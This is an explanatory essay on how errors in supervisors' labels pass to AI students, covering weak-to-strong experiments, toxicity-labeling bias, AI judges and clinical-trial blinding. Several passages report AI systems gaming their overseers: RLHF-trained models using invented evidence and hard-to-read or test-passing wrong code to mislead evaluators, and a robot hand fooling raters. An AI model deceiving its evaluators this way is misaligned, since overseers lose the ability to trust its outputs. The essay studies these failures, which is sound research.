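Random flips are the closest of the six to classical error. They shrink the differences between cases but don't change the most likely answer. Reversing labels by prompt length is strongly non-classical, because the input determines which labels are wrong. Reversing the labels of borderline cases also makes the error depend on the inputs, but it changes the average label by only 10 points here. The same number of reversals among the clearest cases changes it by almost 100, even though all these mistakes count equally toward the error rate.

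A real student can learn different things from sets of labels with the same average error. To reproduce errors on long prompts, it needs to detect length and reverse its answer. Errors on the clearest cases may be harder for a pretrained model to reproduce, because it has to contradict the answers it would otherwise give most confidently.

Burns and colleagues found that PGR varied greatly between the patterns. Students trained on labels with random errors performed well, and students generally did better when the errors were harder to imitate. The paper reports PGR by pattern only in a chart of three datasets, without numerical values, so the evidence supports this general conclusion better than an exact ranking of the six patterns.

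### Students copy more as training continues

The patterns also differed in how quickly students copied them. With the weak model's labels, students often improved at first and then began to learn its mistakes. When the errors were on long prompts, students learned them much sooner. With random flips, students often kept improving throughout training because they learned the task but not the flips.

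Burns and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in their main experiments. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy at predicting which chatbot response people prefer often peaked well before it had seen every training example once. Accuracy then fell because the student was learning patterns in the supervisor's errors that also applied to new examples. Memorizing repeated examples cannot explain this decline, because it began before any example was repeated.

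Stopping training at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 5 percentage points on the chatbot task and 15 on the language tasks. But finding that moment requires correct labels. Choosing the stopping point with weak labels instead raised PGR by only about 5 points on the language tasks.

A confidence loss worked better. This is an extra term in the training objective that favors confident answers from the student, even when they contradict the weak labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent. The student agreed with the supervisor less often, mainly because it repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes.

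*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) offers a possible explanation for the early improvement. It uses artificial images that contain an easy clue, a hard clue or both, along with random noise. The supervisor is a linear network that can use only the easy clues. When an image has only a hard clue, the supervisor's answer depends on the noise, so it is right half the time. The student is a two-layer network that can use both kinds of clue.

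In the simulation, 40 percent of images have only easy clues, 30 percent have only hard clues and 30 percent have both. The supervisor correctly labels nearly all the images with both kinds of clue and half of those with only hard clues. About 75 percent of the labels on images with hard clues are therefore right, which is enough for the student to learn what those clues mean.

Oh and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the student reaches a point early in training when it predicts the true answer for every training image, including the ones its supervisor mislabeled. If training continues, the student can also fit the wrong labels by using the noise in each image. They observed, but did not prove, that the student's accuracy then often falls back to about the supervisor's level.

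The supervisor makes the same mistakes throughout. They act like random noise while the student relies on the clues, and become harmful when the student starts to use the details in each image that caused the mistakes.

The amount of data also matters. The simulated supervisor was 85.1 percent accurate. A student trained on 75 weak labels stayed near that level, one trained on 2,000 surpassed it, and one trained on 20,000 became almost perfect before declining. In a test on altered images of handwritten digits, the student was 1.4 points less accurate than its supervisor with 500 labels, 2.4 points more accurate with 1,000 and 0.7 points more accurate with 2,500. The drop between 1,000 and 2,500 labels is only suggestive, because there were five runs at each size and the results varied considerably.

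### Writing the weak label into the prompt

Burns and colleagues also tried making imitation as easy as possible. They kept the weak labels and added to every prompt a sentence that stated the weak model's answer and asked for the student's opinion.

| Training method | Usual PGR | PGR with the weak label in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | About 0.2 | 0.002 ± 0.003 |
| With the confidence loss | About 0.8 | 0.046 ± 0.108 |

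With ordinary training, the students performed almost no better than their supervisor. The confidence loss still helped on several tasks, but its average benefit was small and uncertain.

An economist would get a similar result by regressing reported pay on schooling and reported pay itself. Reported pay would get a coefficient of 1 and schooling a coefficient of 0, so the predictions would contain the entire reporting error. This is the most non-classical case possible, because the inputs include the label along with its errors.

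Yet the original prompts already determined the weak model's answers, so an unrestricted student with unlimited data would have had a PGR of zero even without the extra sentence, which only made the answers easier to find. The usual PGR of 0.2 must therefore have come from the difficulty of imitating the weak model, not from randomness in its errors.

### Larger students repeated fewer mistakes

In the ordinary experiments, students' agreement with their supervisor was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which means that they copied some of its errors. Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed less with their supervisor's mistakes, although they might be expected to copy more because they can fit more complicated patterns. They suggest that the errors of smaller models may be hard for larger pretrained models to fit, at least when fine-tuning data is limited.

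Guessing may be a simpler explanation for part of the trend. A student that guesses on hard yes-or-no questions will agree with about half of its supervisor's mistakes on them, even if it copies nothing. A larger student knows more of the answers and guesses less, so it would agree with fewer of those mistakes even if its tendency to copy stayed the same.

One way to reduce this problem is to look only at questions that the ceiling model answers correctly, since the student should be able to get them right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) made this comparison with open models in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, and trained each pair on 15 of the original language tasks using the confidence loss.

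When the supervisor was wrong and the ceiling model was right, the student was right 71.9 percent of the time and gave the supervisor's wrong answer the other 28.1 percent, even though the confidence loss discourages copying. When the supervisor was right and the ceiling model was wrong, the student was right 42.2 percent of the time. So some of what it learned from the supervisor was useful knowledge that training on correct labels had not brought out. Both percentages may partly reflect chance, because a model's answers to borderline questions can change between training runs.

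The experiment also confirmed the basic weak-to-strong result outside OpenAI. Average accuracy was 79.2 percent for the supervisors, 82.5 percent for the students and 86.3 percent for the ceiling models, which gives a PGR of about 0.46. A student that combined the knowledge of its supervisor and the ceiling model could have a PGR above 1, because at least one of the two was right on 89.2 percent of questions.

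### Supervisors that make different mistakes

Goel and colleagues also asked whether a student learns more from a supervisor whose mistakes differ from its own. Their measure of similarity adjusts for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Suppose two models each answer 90 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on 82 percent of questions. If they instead agree on 91 percent, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The full measure uses the models' probabilities instead of only their final answers.

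Students improved more over their own starting accuracy when they were less similar to their supervisor before training, with a correlation of −0.85. Much of this correlation reflects differences in accuracy, since a student has more to gain from a supervisor that is more accurate than it is. After Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy gap, the correlation was −0.35, so similarity explained about 12 percent of the remaining variation in the students' gains. They do not claim to have established causation, which would require making models less similar without reducing their abilities.

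Similarity between the judge and the model being judged can also bias the labels themselves. Language models judging whether other models' answers were correct tended to give higher scores to models that resembled them, even after adjustment for accuracy. One 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model as 71 percent correct and a larger Llama model as 67 percent correct. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small model scored 41 percent and the larger one 51 percent. A student trained on such judgments could learn to favor the Qwen model's answers if it can recognize their style.

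Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. This is compatible with the finding about larger students, because that finding concerns large differences in size between student and supervisor, while Goel and colleagues compared models of roughly equal ability. A supervisor nearly as capable as its student might make fewer mistakes, but the student may be more likely to share them.

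### Would human errors be easier to copy?

Burns and colleagues warn that their results may be too optimistic about human supervision. Future models will probably be good at predicting what people think and say, because they learn from so much human writing. The students in these experiments had no comparable training in imitating small language models. A student may therefore reproduce a common human misconception more easily than a small model's mistake, and the tendency of larger students to copy fewer mistakes may not last.

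The artificial errors don't test the effect of coherent mistaken beliefs. Reversing labels on long prompts produces mistakes that follow a simple rule but don't form a coherent set of beliefs. A person with a mistaken belief about medicine might answer many related questions wrongly in a consistent way, and the same belief may have appeared in the student's pretraining data. That person might also make careless slips. The mixed-label experiment on science questions suggests that a student would discard the slips and keep the misconception, but it doesn't estimate how common each is among people.

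The experiments also omit supervisors who rely on evidence outside the student's input. Random flips imitate such a supervisor only if the outside evidence makes mistakes equally likely for every kind of text. A doctor who relies on an examination, for example, could make more mistakes for one group of patients than for another, and the scans might show which group a patient belongs to.

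## Are the errors of real supervisors classical?

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay on the website of MIRI, an AI safety research institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky lists reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. In item 20, he argues that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so a system that learns to predict their ratings accurately has to learn the errors too. It will predict high ratings for cases that fool people. If it also searches for whatever would get the highest rating, it will find such cases.

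In our notation, the claim is that the average label error E[e|X] changes with the student's inputs, and that a capable student learns how it changes. The conclusion that this is lethal also depends on how powerful the system is and how hard it pursues high ratings, which regression theory does not cover.

### What each side assumes about the student

In *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a dialogue Zack Davis posted on the forum LessWrong in 2024, an optimistic character points out that neural networks tolerate a lot of label noise. They can learn to read handwritten digits from data with twenty noisy labels for every correct one. She asks why biased human ratings wouldn't reduce performance by a similarly small amount.

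A network can still learn to choose the correct label when noisy labels outnumber correct ones twenty to one, if the noisy labels are spread evenly over the ten digits. An image of a 1 then gets the label "1" three times in 21 and each of the other labels twice, so the correct label is still the most common.

In the comments on the dialogue, one reader noted that networks also did well when the wrong labels were biased toward classes that are easy to confuse. The same reader cited the weak-to-strong experiments by Burns and colleagues, in which larger students kept improving on labels from a supervisor of fixed size. John Wentworth, who took the pessimistic side, replied that the correct label had never been less common than a wrong one in the biased-noise tests. Accuracy was near 90 percent when the correct label was slightly more common than any wrong one, and about 50 percent when a wrong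 label was equally common. Yudkowsky's argument includes cases where most raters give the same wrong answer, and Wentworth expects a network to learn the wrong answer in those cases.

His explanation matches the theory of what training rewards. If raters label 20 percent of the 1s as 7s, the network learns to give "7" a 20 percent probability and still answers "1". But another commenter pointed out that accuracy had started to fall while the correct label was still the most common one, perhaps because noisier labels require more data.

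A third commenter used decks of cards to show why the arrangement of errors matters. In a simplified version, every card should read 0, but a third of them read 1. If the wrong cards are in random places, the best prediction is always 0, which is right for every card in a correct deck. If every third card is wrong, a predictor that can see positions will learn to predict 1 for those cards, and will get them wrong in a correct deck. A predictor that cannot see positions would learn the same thing from both decks.

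Wentworth also made a rough estimate from the charts of Burns and colleagues, using a supervisor that answers 60 percent of questions correctly. The student contradicts about a tenth of the supervisor's correct answers, and so gets 6 percent of all questions wrong this way. It also repeats about 70 percent of the supervisor's mistakes, which makes it wrong on another 28 percent. Wentworth attributed all 28 points to learning the supervisor's errors and concluded that this was already the main obstacle to better performance.

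One objection was that a student can miss the same hard questions as its supervisor without copying anything. Goel and colleagues counted only mistakes that a ceiling model avoided, and their figure was much lower, at 28 percent. This supports the objection, although their models and training loss were different.

The two sides also disagree about pretraining. Davis argued that language models get most of their abilities from pretraining on text, and that training on human ratings changes them only a little. Wentworth answered that pretraining on internet text already teaches a model how people can be fooled, which should make rater mistakes easier to learn. Another commenter expected that stopping training early could usually prevent a student from getting worse, but that its performance would level off. Early stopping depends on the student learning the task faster than the errors.

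The reader who had cited the weak-to-strong results later narrowed the claim, saying that labeling mistakes would make some things go wrong but that Yudkowsky's point was not an "obvious lethality". The remaining disagreement is about how well a student's inputs predict real supervisors' errors, and how quickly the student learns those errors. Researchers can investigate the first question by comparing a supervisor's labels with better ones.

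### A labeler that mistakes "you" for toxicity

The most detailed comparison of this kind for AI labelers is Yue's study of 1.25 million comments on news articles. Crowd raters had judged whether each comment was toxic, and Yue asked Claude Haiku 5.5 the same question with the same definitions. The table shows how often each labeler wrongly flagged comments that the crowd had called non-toxic, by the number of second-person words (such as "you" and "your") in the comment. The single-rater figures compare one randomly chosen rater with the majority of the others.

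| Labeler | No second-person words | Four or more |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 12.1% | 50.9% |
| Claude Sonnet | 16.5% | 51.5% |
| Detoxify, a toxicity classifier | 2.6% | 8.4% |
| A single crowd rater | 5.9% | 10.0% |

The increase for Haiku is not a side effect of longer comments, since it appears among comments of similar length too.

Among the non-toxic comments, 23 percent of those that start a thread contain a second-person word, compared with 61 percent of those six or more replies down. This largely explains the false rise in toxicity under Haiku's labels, which is 0.93 percentage points per reply level. Under the crowd's labels, toxicity falls by 0.12 points per level. Over five levels, Haiku's trend adds 4.7 points, while the crowd labels only 7.6 percent of all the comments toxic.

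Reply depth is the regressor here. The two slopes differ by 1.05 points per level, which by the bias formula is the slope of Haiku's error on depth. Yue attributes 90 percent of this difference to false positives that become more common with depth.

Haiku labeled the text of each comment without being given its depth, so its errors vary with depth only because the use of "you" does. When Yue compared comments with the same number of second-person words, the difference in slopes shrank to almost zero (−0.05 points per level). This resembles the earlier example in which city dwellers overstated their pay. A regression that included the number of second-person words would estimate the coefficient on depth about correctly, but its estimate of the coefficient on those words would be badly wrong.

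A comment that contains "you" may also contain a question or a disagreement, so Yue edited the comments to test whether the word itself caused the false rise. In a sample of about 60,000 comments, replacing second-person words with third-person ones removed two thirds of the rise, and all of it in comparisons within the same thread. Changing "they" to "you" in harmless replies raised the share that Haiku flagged from 9.8 to 14.6 percent. For example, Haiku called a comment toxic when it recommended that "you" read an awesome article, but not when "you" was replaced with "they".

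The false rise grew when the prompt stated that addressing someone is not by itself toxic, and much more, to about 2.1 points per level, when Haiku reasoned at length before answering. It also grew when Haiku was shown the comment that each reply answered. Part of the false rise came from how readily the models flag comments. When Yue asked for ratings from 0 to 100 and flagged only as many comments as the crowd had, it fell to 0.39 points for Haiku and 0.49 for Sonnet.

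Yue did not train a student on these labels, but a student that reads the comments would have little trouble copying the errors, because second-person words are easy to detect. The errors also contain little randomness, since only 2.4 percent of Haiku's flags changed when it labeled the sample again later.

All seven language models in the study flagged comments containing "you" too often. When set to flag at the same rate as the crowd, they were between 3.3 and 5.1 times as likely to flag a harmless comment containing at least four such words as one containing none. The effect of this bias on the trend varied widely. Gemma showed no clear false rise, and Qwen, at its own threshold, showed an exaggerated fall because its other errors pulled the trend down. Haiku had the same bias on Reddit, Gab and Wikipedia discussion pages, but not in conversations between people and chatbots, where most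 harmless messages address the other party anyway.

### Could the crowd be wrong instead?

This study treats a vote as the truth, counting a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters (usually four) called it toxic or very toxic. The raters read each comment without the one it replied to, so they might have missed hostility that the models detected.

Yue tested this in several ways. The share of comments that the crowd labels toxic falls with depth whether the label requires votes from 30 percent of raters or 80 percent. It also falls among 9,903 replies that other raters judged after reading the parent comment. Among comments in which no rater found anything wrong, Haiku flagged 8.3 percent of those with no second-person words and 42.9 percent of those with four or more. Votes for identity attacks and rejections by the platform's moderators do rise with depth among the supposedly harmless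 comments, but at most a quarter as fast as Haiku's false positives.

These checks mostly rely on people who could share a blind spot. No rater called the comment "Clearly, you ate lead paint chips as a child" toxic, though many readers would take it as an insult. Haiku flagged it, but not when "you" was changed to "they". An insult to someone's face may be worse than the same insult about a third person, so some of what Yue counts as error could reflect a stricter standard of toxicity. A stricter standard does not explain the flag on the awesome article. It would also have to be much stricter than the crowd's, counting as toxic about half of the comments with four or more second-person words that the crowd called harmless.

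### What misleads human raters

Crowd raters did well in this comparison partly because most people can judge toxicity by reading. They do worse when they have to check facts. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models write answers in more and less assertive styles, then compared the errors crowd workers found with those the researchers found. The crowd workers missed more factual errors in the assertive answers. A model can easily detect an assertive tone, so one trained on such ratings could learn to treat that tone as a sign of being right. The paper also reports preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models more assertive.

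A rater's error rates can also change when a model trains on the ratings. Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. They gave evaluators 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long text or written a correct computer program. After the training, the models were better at convincing the evaluators but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the questions and by 18 for the programs.

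When answering questions, the trained models had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. When writing programs, they had learned to produce code that was hard to read or that passed the evaluators' simple tests despite being wrong. In our terms, the false-positive rate depended on the style of the answer, and training made the misleading styles more common. An error rate measured on the original model's answers would have greatly underestimated the error rate on the trained model's answers. The evaluators worked under time pressure, as many paid raters do, and people with more time might have caught more mistakes.

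In a 2017 experiment mentioned in the LessWrong discussion, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and judged whether it had grasped a ball. The system learned to hold the hand between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp. The raters' mistakes depended on the position of the hand, which the system controlled.

Davis noted that this system learned entirely by trial and error, whereas a language model starts from human text and usually has to stay close to it. He cited a 2020 summarization experiment by Stiennon and colleagues as evidence that staying close helps. In the experiment, one model wrote summaries and another, trained on human ratings, scored them. As the summarizing model moved further from its starting point, the scores kept rising, but people liked the summaries more at first and then less. Wentworth objected that because people provided both the training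 ratings and the final judgments, the experiment could show where the scoring model departed from the raters but not where the raters were wrong. He gave the example of an answer with detailed citations that nobody has time to check. If raters reward the citations, the model may learn to invent them, and further ratings would not expose the problem.

### AI judges that accept almost everything

Many developers now use language models to judge the output of other models. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and the same 14 models judged whether each piece was valid. Human experts checked the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5 percent of it invalid because it was incorrect or referred to code that did not exist.

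Most judges accepted more than 96 percent of the valid feedback, but they typically rejected less than 25 percent of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5 percent, but it also rejected more valid feedback than any other judge. Because so little of the feedback was invalid, a judge could accept nearly everything and still have high overall accuracy.

Such labels understate real differences. The experts judged 86.5 percent of GPT-4's feedback valid, compared with 95.4 percent of Claude 3 Opus's. A judge that accepts 96 percent of valid feedback and 75 percent of invalid feedback would accept 93.2 and 95.0 percent, shrinking the gap from 8.9 points to 1.9. The problem would be worse for a student trained on this judge's labels. Even if it could recognize invalid feedback perfectly, it would learn that such feedback is labeled "valid" 75 percent of the time,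 so its most likely answer would always be "valid".

Random mistakes alone would cause this. A ranking by the student's probabilities could still be right, as with other uniform error rates. Jain and colleagues studied only one task, and their judges date from 2025 or earlier, so the error rates may not hold for newer models.

### Disagreement and shared bias

Raters often disagree, and it is tempting to treat disagreement as a measure of how bad the labels are. But a student may be able to average out disagreement, and it cannot average out a bias that the raters share. Suppose that rater j gives case i the score

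S_ij = Y_i + c(X_i) + d_ij,

where c(X_i) is an error that all raters make on cases of this kind, and d_ij is an individual error that averages zero for every kind of case. If the individual errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 1, averaging four raters reduces their effect to 0.5, and averaging 100 reduces it to 0.1. The shared error stays the same. Raters who all trust assertive text will agree with one another more when the text is assertive, and be wrong together.

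With yes-or-no labels, a majority vote can make a shared bias worse. If each rater has a 30 percent chance of being wrong about a case, a majority of five independent raters is wrong 16 percent of the time, and a majority of 25 is wrong 2 percent of the time. But if the case is misleading and each rater has a 60 percent chance of being wrong, the majority of five is wrong 68 percent of the time, and the majority of 25 is wrong 85 percent.

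The toxicity data contain an example of disagreement that mostly averages out. Toxicity falls by 0.08 points per level of replies when one randomly chosen rater labels each comment, and by 0.12 when the label is the majority vote of the other raters. The single rater's mistakes weaken the trend without reversing it, as expected of mistakes unrelated to reply depth. Yue also measured how many times more often toxic comments get toxic replies than non-toxic comments do. The ratio is 1.63 with one rater per comment, 2.10 with three and 2.39 with all of them. Noise weakens this relation through the labels of both the original comment and the reply.

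Voting did not remove the AI judges' bias. A majority vote of the 14 models caught only 19.2 percent of the invalid feedback, and when Jain and colleagues rejected any item that at least four judges had rejected, they still caught only 30.9 percent. The majority vote would have caught even less if the judges' mistakes had been independent. If each judge had a separate 25 percent chance of rejecting any invalid item, at least seven of them would reject it only about 4 percent of the time. The judges must have tended to accept and reject the same items, although missing verdicts, which count against an item, could explain a little of the difference. So something about the feedback or the program probably determines which mistakes get through, and a student reading the same text might learn it.

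Even with one rater per case, a student can average out individual differences if each case goes to a randomly chosen rater, because strict and lenient raters balance out across similar cases. But if a strict rater handles all the medical questions and a lenient one handles all the legal questions, their personal standards create a difference between the labels for the two subjects, and a student that can tell medicine from law will learn it.

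Disagreement can also mean that there is no single correct label. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, note that developers usually combine several human ratings into one supposedly correct rating per item, even when the item or the instructions are ambiguous. If half of all careful readers would call a comment toxic, a label that differs from the majority's may only reflect which readers happened to vote. Expertise does not necessarily remove disagreement. Hardy, in *All that Glitters*, found that expert ratings of the quality of classroom teaching had very low reliability. He warns that with such poor labels, standard measures can hide both how bad the labels are and how good a model is.

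## Which student inputs keep the supervisor's error classical?

In Yue's study, the word "you" misled the AI labelers, and a student reading the same comments could also see that word. Other misleading cues may be hidden from the student, irrelevant to the truth, or avoidable for the supervisor. Each possibility suggests a way to keep the student from learning the error.

### A hidden cue is an omitted variable

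Split the label error into two parts:

e = g(Z) + v.

Z stands for the supervisor's cues, g(Z) is the average error that the supervisor makes when it has those cues, and v is noise that averages zero whatever the cues and the student's inputs are. The noise drops out of the average error at each value of the inputs, which leaves

E[e|X] = E[g(Z)|X].

The student is safe if this average is the same at every value of X. Its inputs may predict some of the supervisor's cues, as long as they do not predict g(Z). If they predict g(Z), it is what econometricians call an omitted variable. It affects the outcome and is correlated with a regressor, but the regression leaves it out, so the regressor's coefficient picks up its effect.

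Suppose a grader who likes long essays reports quality + 0.5 × length. The student has one input, X, which happens to equal quality. Both X and length have variance 1, and length rises by r for each unit of X. If w is the part of length that X does not predict, the label is

S = X + 0.5(rX + w) = (1 + 0.5r)X + 0.5w.

If r = 0, the student learns the correct slope of 1, and the grader's preference for length only adds scatter. If r = 0.6, the student learns a slope of 1.3. If r = −0.6, meaning that better essays tend to be shorter, it learns a slope of 0.7.

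A slope of 1.3 on a single input exaggerates the differences between essays but doesn't change their order. With two inputs, the order can change. Let quality be X₁ + X₂, where X₁ and X₂ are unrelated, and let length rise by 0.6 for each unit of X₁ but not change with X₂. The student learns 1.3X₁ + X₂. It predicts 1.3 for an essay with X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 0, and 1.2 for an essay with X₁ = 0 and X₂ = 1.2, although the second essay is better.

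### Withholding the cue from the student

A student given length as well as X learns X + 0.5 × length, so its predictions contain the grader's entire mistake, which has a mean square of 0.25. Without length, the student can learn only the part of the mistake that X predicts, 0.5rX, which has a mean square of 0.09 at r = 0.6 and zero at r = 0. Removing an input never increases the variance of the error the student learns, but it eliminates the error only if the remaining inputs do not predict g(Z).

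Yue's regression left out the number of second-person words, but reply depth predicted it, so the error remained.

Withholding a cue is harder when the student reads text, because length and tone are properties of the text itself. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) gives an example in which the supervisor is a simple rule that labels a document's sentiment. The label is positive if the document contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible", and other documents get no label. A student that weighs each word separately can put a large weight on those two words and none on any other. It then matches every label, including the wrong ones, and can only guess about documents that contain neither word.

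Someone could delete the two words from the student's copy of each document, but other words would still predict them. The student should learn from some of these, such as "brilliant", which might appear alongside "incredible" because both are praise. But if the documents are film reviews, and reviewers write "incredible special effects" even about films they dislike, the student would learn to overrate films whose reviews mention special effects.

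### Giving the student the cue and holding it fixed

The opposite approach includes length among the student's inputs during training. The student learns a slope of 1 on X and 0.5 on length for any r, as long as X does not perfectly predict length. When the student scores essays, its developers enter the same length for all of them, so its predictions are X plus a constant.

Holding length fixed causes a problem if length is related to true quality. Suppose that, for a given X, true quality rises by 0.2 with each unit of length, and the supervisor's error adds another 0.5. The labels then rise by 0.7, and we can't tell from them how much of the rise is error. Holding length fixed removes both the error and the real difference in quality.

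LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) applied this method, called style control, to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. LMSYS, the research group behind the site, ranks the chatbots with a logit regression. Each chatbot gets a strength, and the log-odds that A beats B are A's strength minus B's. Style control adds terms for the differences between the two answers in length and in the numbers of headers, lists and bold phrases:

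log-odds that A wins = strength of A − strength of B + γ · (style of A − style of B).

The coefficients γ measure the effect of style on votes, so the strengths compare the chatbots as if their answers had the same length and formatting.

LMSYS divides each style difference by the two answers' total, so 20 extra words matter more between short answers than between long ones. Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold phrases. If the features are scaled to a standard deviation of 1, an answer one standard deviation longer than the other would win about 56 percent of the votes between equally strong chatbots.

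The regressions also contain a small case of omitted-variable bias. When LMSYS controlled for formatting but not length, the coefficient on lists was 0.111. Adding length reduced it to 0.031. Longer answers presumably contain more lists, so without a length term the coefficient on lists partly reflected voters' preference for length.

The table shows how controlling for both length and formatting changed some of the rankings. The hard prompts are a more demanding subset.

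| Chatbot | Rank, all prompts | Rank, hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

The small models GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini had apparently gained many votes through style. This matches the anecdotal impressions that prompted the analysis, but there was no independent measure of quality to confirm that the new ranking is more accurate. The ranking also depends on which features the regression controls for. Claude 3 Opus moves from 16th place to 14th with a control for length alone, to 8th with controls for formatting alone, and to 10th with both.

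LMSYS acknowledges that length may be correlated with quality. For example, an answer to a reasoning problem that explains its steps is longer and may be better. The regression estimates a separate strength for each chatbot, so the length coefficient comes from contests between the same two chatbots in which the lengths differ. If people vote for the longer answer in those contests because it is more complete, the coefficient includes some deserved credit, and style control takes that credit away from chatbots that tend to give complete answers. LMSYS planned randomized trials to separate the effect of length from that of quality.

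A later analysis, Arena's *Sentiment Control*, added controls for the number of emojis and the tone of the answer, which another language model rated from very negative to very positive. The rankings changed again, with Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick falling and Claude 3.7 rising. The first list of style features had therefore probably left out cues that influence voters.

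Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time, and very negative answers beat them 54 percent of the time. Arena attributes the second result to people who ask a chatbot to make fun of them. For those prompts, a harsh tone is part of a good answer, but a regression that holds tone fixed treats tone as irrelevant to quality.

Holding a cue fixed is harder when the student is a neural network that reads the answers. Its developers might include a separate term for length during training and drop it afterwards. But the network can also infer length from the text, so the part they keep may still favor long answers. The voting data avoid this problem because the regression identifies each answer only by the chatbot that wrote it, and one chatbot's answers vary in length.

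In July 2026, Arena introduced rankings that use reward models, which are trained to predict people's preferences, based on millions of its users' votes (Arena, *Product Changelog*, 2026). A reward model could learn the voters' taste for length and tone. That month, Arena also began to rank chatbots by the factual accuracy of their answers, which measures one part of quality without depending on votes alone.

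### Hiding the student's inputs from the supervisor

The third approach changes what the supervisor sees. Clinical trials have long done this through blinding. A trial randomly assigns patients to treatment or control, and an assessor then judges how each patient is doing. In a regression of the assessor's judgments on treatment, treatment is the only input. An assessor who knows which patients received the treatment may expect them to do better and judge them more generously. Blinded assessors do not know who received it, so their expectations about the treatment cannot affect their judgments of individual patients.

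The most direct evidence comes from trials in which both kinds of assessor judged the same outcome. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, found 21 such trials with 4,391 patients. Most of the outcomes required judgment, such as whether a wound had healed or how severe a patient's angina was. The table shows how many patients the assessors counted as treatment failures across all the trials.

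| Group | Failures, blinded assessors | Failures, non-blinded assessors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 649 | 421 | −35% |
| Control | 686 | 563 | −18% |

Non-blinded assessors were more optimistic than blinded ones about all patients, especially treated ones. If the two groups were equally large, the blinded assessors found 5 percent fewer failures with the treatment than without it, and the non-blinded assessors found 25 percent fewer. If we take the blinded judgments as the truth, the non-blinded assessors missed a larger share of failures among treated patients, which is differential misclassification.

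For each trial, Hróbjartsson and colleagues calculated an odds ratio, the odds of failure with the treatment divided by the odds without it. A lower odds ratio makes the treatment look better. On average, the non-blinded odds ratio was 0.64 times the blinded one (95 percent confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96). If blinded assessors found an odds ratio of 0.80, non-blinded ones would typically find about 0.51.

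The two kinds of assessor agreed on a median of 78 percent of patients in the 12 trials with the necessary data. Removing the bias from a trial would have required changing the assessments of a median of only 3 percent of patients. In a multiple sclerosis trial with 140 patients, changing two would have been enough. Most of the disagreement seems to have caused no bias, because it affected both groups alike.

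The bias can also change direction. In one trial comparing a new pill with an intravenous version of the same drug, the non-blinded assessments favored the older intravenous treatment. Assessors' expectations differ between trials, so Hróbjartsson and colleagues advise against using the average bias as a correction factor.

A larger study, *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020), reached a different result. It compared trials with and without blinding that addressed the same question, using 142 meta-analyses that covered 1,153 trials. For outcomes that required an observer's judgment, the average odds ratio without blinding was 1.01 times the one with blinding, with a 95 percent interval from 0.86 to 1.18. This result did not clearly vary with how much judgment the outcome required. Hróbjartsson is an author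 of both studies.

Chance is a poor explanation for the gap between them, since the second interval excludes an average exaggeration as large as 36 percent. Other differences between blinded and non-blinded trials could have hidden some bias, but if weak methods tend to exaggerate benefits, the known differences should have had the opposite effect. Trials with blinded assessors were also more likely to have concealed which group the next patient would join and to have complete data, so they should have shown smaller benefits even if blinding itself did nothing.

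Misclassified trials could be part of the answer. Moustgaard and colleagues often had to infer from a published report whether the assessors were blinded, and they counted unclear cases as not blinded. Any resulting misclassification is error in a regressor, which pulls the estimated difference toward zero. The kinds of trial also differed. Drug trials made up 65 percent of the larger collection, while 71 percent of the trials with both blinded and unblinded assessors studied surgery or another procedure, where assessors may have stronger expectations.

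The 2012 comparison is better evidence that knowing the treatment can bias a supervisor, because the patients and the outcome were the same. But the two assessments often differed in other ways, such as when they took place or whether the assessor saw the patient or a photograph. The 2020 comparison is a better guide to ordinary trials, and it suggests that the average bias there is small. Two later reviews show the same split. *The impact of blinding on trial results* finds moderate-certainty evidence of exaggerated benefits from comparisons within trials, but only low-certainty evidence from comparisons between trials. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* looked at side effects in 858 trials and found no average difference between blinded and non-blinded assessors (ratio 1.00, interval 0.94 to 1.07).

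Moustgaard and colleagues still recommend blinding, which can matter even if assessors' biases average out to zero. If assessors favor the treatment in some trials and disfavor it in others, their biases can cancel across a thousand trials and still distort each one. A student usually learns from one group of supervisors, so it would learn whatever bias that group has.

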